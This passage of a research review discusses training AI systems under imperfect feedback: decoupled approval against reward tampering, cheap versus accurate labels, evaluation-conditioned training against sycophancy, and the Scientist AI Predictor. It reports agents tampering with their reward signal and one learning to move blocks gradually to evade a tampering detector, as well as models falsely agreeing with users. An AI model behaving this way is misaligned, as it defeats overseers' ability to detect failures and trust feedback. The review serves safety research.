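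A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total can be as high as 10. Liang and colleagues' bound on the error from stopping is then about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound shrinks because the formula gives late consequences little weight, so even when the bound is small, the simulation may miss late consequences that people care about.

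Some bad advice goes undetected even in hindsight. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked them out of a suitable product would have lost no approval. Buyers learned only whether the item met their requirement. Someone who paid double the lowest suitable price would have a true utility of 0.5 and no reason to complain. Waiting doesn't help with Wentworth's plaque either, since nobody will ever inspect it. A simulator could include the engraver's mistake only if it already contained the information the evaluator lacks.

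### Approval for actions the agent didn't take

When feedback arrives after an action, the agent may already have interfered with it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the policy produce two actions independently at each step. The agent carries out one and the supervisor scores the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the scored action only. The score reflects the action's long-term merits, so the agent doesn't have to plan for later rewards.

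In an invented example, an agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the score before it reaches the agent. The agent currently does each half the time.

| | Working | Pressing the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor's score | 1 | 0 |
| Score received in ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Average score received in decoupled training | 6 | 5 |

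In ordinary training, only pressing gets the bonus. In decoupled training, the agent presses the button half the time regardless of which action the supervisor is scoring, so both actions' scores rise by 5 on average and working still scores 1 higher than pressing. Uesato and colleagues prove that when tampering adds the same amount to every score, the average change to the policy is the same as it would be without tampering. This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise the tampering.

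The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it can push or throw.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
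| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that doesn't pass through the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents trained with decoupled approval disturbed the blocks as often as the agent in the last row, which gains nothing by doing so. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling lowered tampering from 26 to 12 percent. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came without decoupling, from scoring each action on its merits instead of letting the agent plan for future reward. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek the blocks out.

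The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. This is a small precedent for METR's worry about a model learning to avoid detection.

Decoupling can fail when tampering favours particular answers. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the supervisor is scoring a press. If the agent presses with probability p, pressing receives an average score of 10p and working receives 1, so training favours pressing once p exceeds 10 percent. Uesato and colleagues call such actions *self-aggrandizing*. They suspect that decoupling may still be safe when these actions are rare, as it is here when p is below 10 percent, but they leave the proof to future work. An assistant would violate the method's assumption by convincing its user that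 flattery is a virtue, but not by making the user more generous about everything.

The theory also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. In the experiment, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from a person. A human supervisor would have to judge an action without seeing its results, because the agent never took it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder. The task is close to ranking possible actions, which Wentworth thought would work only as long as people understood the plans. Decoupled approval protects a good judgement from interference, but the supervisor loses the later evidence that hindsight feedback depends on.

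### A few accurate labels among many cheap ones

Careful judgements take more time or effort than quick ones, because the evaluator has to investigate a plan or wait for its results. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds. They set a notional price of $1 for an accurate label and 10 cents for a cheap one, which came from a small language model. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones, and tested it on questions about common sense and reading comprehension.

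| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A small budget buys too few accurate labels to teach the task, so cheap ones do better. With a large budget, there is no reason to buy cheap labels. With a budget in between, a mixture is best, because cheap labels teach the model most of the task and then stop helping. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but the accurate ones still took about half the money.

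Making better use of what the model already knew also saved money. Putting two worked examples in each prompt raised accuracy at the $65 budget from 70 to 75 percent, even though the examples had cheap labels. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. Ten were enough for GPT-4o mini to reach 92 percent accuracy on a set of exam questions, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which cheap labels were worth buying.

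These results may not carry over to evaluators whom a system can mislead. The mistakes in the cheap labels came from a small model and probably differ from those a person would make when reading a clean log. A budget of $257, divided as in the table, buys about 135 accurate labels. If hidden failures make up 2 percent of all cases, a random sample of that size would include only two or three, which the model might treat as noise.

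Developers could look for the most useful cases to label accurately. Mallen and Belrose tried choosing the cases about which the model was least certain after training on cheap labels. This raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent at a cost of $257, a difference within the margin of error. The method could make the problem of hidden failures worse, because a model that has learned to treat clean logs as a sign of success will be confident about them, and the money would go to labeling other cases. Choosing cases by how much harm a mistake would do, or inspecting some clean logs at random, would avoid this problem.

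Accurate labels help only where some expert can find out what happened, and a model could learn to predict the expert instead of the outcome. Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble work that challenges human experts. Their tests also couldn't measure accuracy above 99 percent, which matters when rare mistakes are dangerous.

### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

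Mallen and Belrose's model received no indication of which labels were accurate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* presents a method that adds this information to each training prompt by describing the evaluator. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any used in training and hope that the model behaves as if that evaluator were judging it.

In one experiment, a user offers an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model says whether that answer is right. The reward depends on a number s, which represents how suggestible the evaluator is.

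| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's answer is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and appeared in the prompt as a label from 33 to 100 percent. At the end, the researchers set the label to 0 percent. They compared the method with training without labels and training on shuffled labels that didn't match the rewards.

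| | False agreement | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The false agreement rate appears to be a share of all the problems, about half of which came with a wrong answer. If so, the original model must have accepted nearly every wrong answer it saw. Of the nine training runs behind the averages for correct labels, six learned to follow the label and three kept agreeing as the original model did. If those three stayed near the original rate, the other six agreed falsely on roughly a tenth of the problems.

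The reward table makes this an easier test than it may seem. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1 and accepting it earned s, so honesty earned more whenever s was below 1, which was half of the training range. Without labels, the two choices earned the same on average, so a model could do as well by always agreeing as by working out the sum. With labels, it could learn to be honest below about 67 percent and agreeable above that. Applying that rule at 0 percent requires little extrapolation. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if every evaluator in training had preferred flattery.

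The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions at s = 0.25, a level they had left out of training. Developers could do this for addition, where they know the answers, but not for work that no available evaluator can check.

A second experiment came closer to training on nothing but flawed feedback. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political answers written from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, and labeled each prompt with the answer's viewpoint. They then prompted the model to answer from an unbiased perspective. Another language model, used to judge whether paired answers treated the two sides alike, rated 64.8 percent of them even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels and 49.4 percent after training with shuffled labels.

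The untrained model, given the same request to be unbiased, scored 82.0 percent, though it refused more often. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the damage from the slanted data, and the trained model still scored lower than the untrained one. One explanation is that a model can attribute the slant in an answer to the viewpoint in the prompt, so training changes its ordinary behaviour less. This may also be why describing cheating as acceptable helped in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment.

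To use the method, developers have to describe how their evaluators go wrong, for example that a rater is suggestible, so they can't account for a blind spot that nobody has noticed. The researchers reply that describing how people give feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback, and that a partial improvement is still useful. They are less sure about the objection that a model may treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator is present. Since no perfect evaluator exists, the model may go on tailoring its answers to the evaluators it knows. Even a model that took the label seriously might tailor its answers to an ideal human observer, who could still be wrong about the SmartVault.

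### Treating statements as evidence

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, given a fixed body of evidence. It would not learn from anyone's approval. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal safety argument for the system's main component, the Predictor.

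The proposal by Bengio and colleagues starts by rewriting the training data. If an engineer writes "this program is correct", the dataset records that this engineer made that claim on a certain date. Plain factual statements are reserved for direct measurements, the results of computations, proved theorems, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. Users can then ask whether the program is correct, rather than what an engineer would say about it. *AI Safety* (2026), which also describes the proposal, makes the same distinction for a product, whose actual safety the Predictor has to assess from all the available evidence.

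In an invented example, half of a set of programs are correct and the rest contain race conditions. An engineer approves 95 percent of the correct ones and 60 percent of the others. After the engineer approves a program, the probability that it is correct is

   0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61 percent.

A system that imitated the engineer would answer "correct", while an accurate Predictor would answer 61 percent. To do so, the Predictor must learn that the engineer misses race conditions, for example from programs that someone later ran until the bug appeared. If the data contain no such evidence, its answer depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any data.

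Bengio and colleagues also require training to ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers. The training objective depends only on the fixed dataset and the prior, so pleasing or persuading a reader never improves an answer's score. An agent whose goals are based on its own beliefs also gains less from fooling others, but the Predictor isn't meant to have goals. Separate software proposes actions, such as installing a software update, and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely they are to cause harm. It withholds any action whose predicted risk is too high.

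The main result of the 2026 paper is a theorem that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if such Predictors are rare among those that training could start from and nothing in training favours them. To be dangerous in the paper's sense, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes that result from too little data. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the rewriting of the data must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it. That step matters because if it turned "the camera shows a diamond" into "the diamond is in the vault", the Predictor would learn a falsified measurement as a fact.

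Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility results apply to systems like Scientist AI even though these aren't agents. A system without goals can still generalise badly. As with the two reporters for the SmartVault, one Predictor might treat "the diamond is in the vault" as a claim about the diamond, while another might treat it as a claim about what a careful person would conclude. Both might fit the dataset.

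However, the second impossibility theorem covers only training methods that are indifferent between two such systems, and Scientist AI's design is meant to favour the honest one. When the dataset keeps claims apart from measurements, every case where a measurement proved careful people wrong counts against the second Predictor. Bengio and colleagues recognise that wording alone can't determine what a factual statement means, and say that the wider pattern of evidence has to. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, so the two positions may be closer than they seem.

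The remaining disagreement concerns cases where no measurement has ever contradicted people. In those cases, the prior and the network's inductive bias determine which of the two Predictors training finds. The argument from rarity doesn't obviously settle which one. A Predictor that always gave a careful person's conclusion would underestimate harm wherever that person would be fooled. Its mistakes would be coordinated, but one simple rule would produce them all, without many separate coincidences. Researchers could test how readily training finds that rule by giving a small Predictor both claims and measurements, leaving out the measurements for one kind of case that people usually get wrong, and then asking it about those cases.
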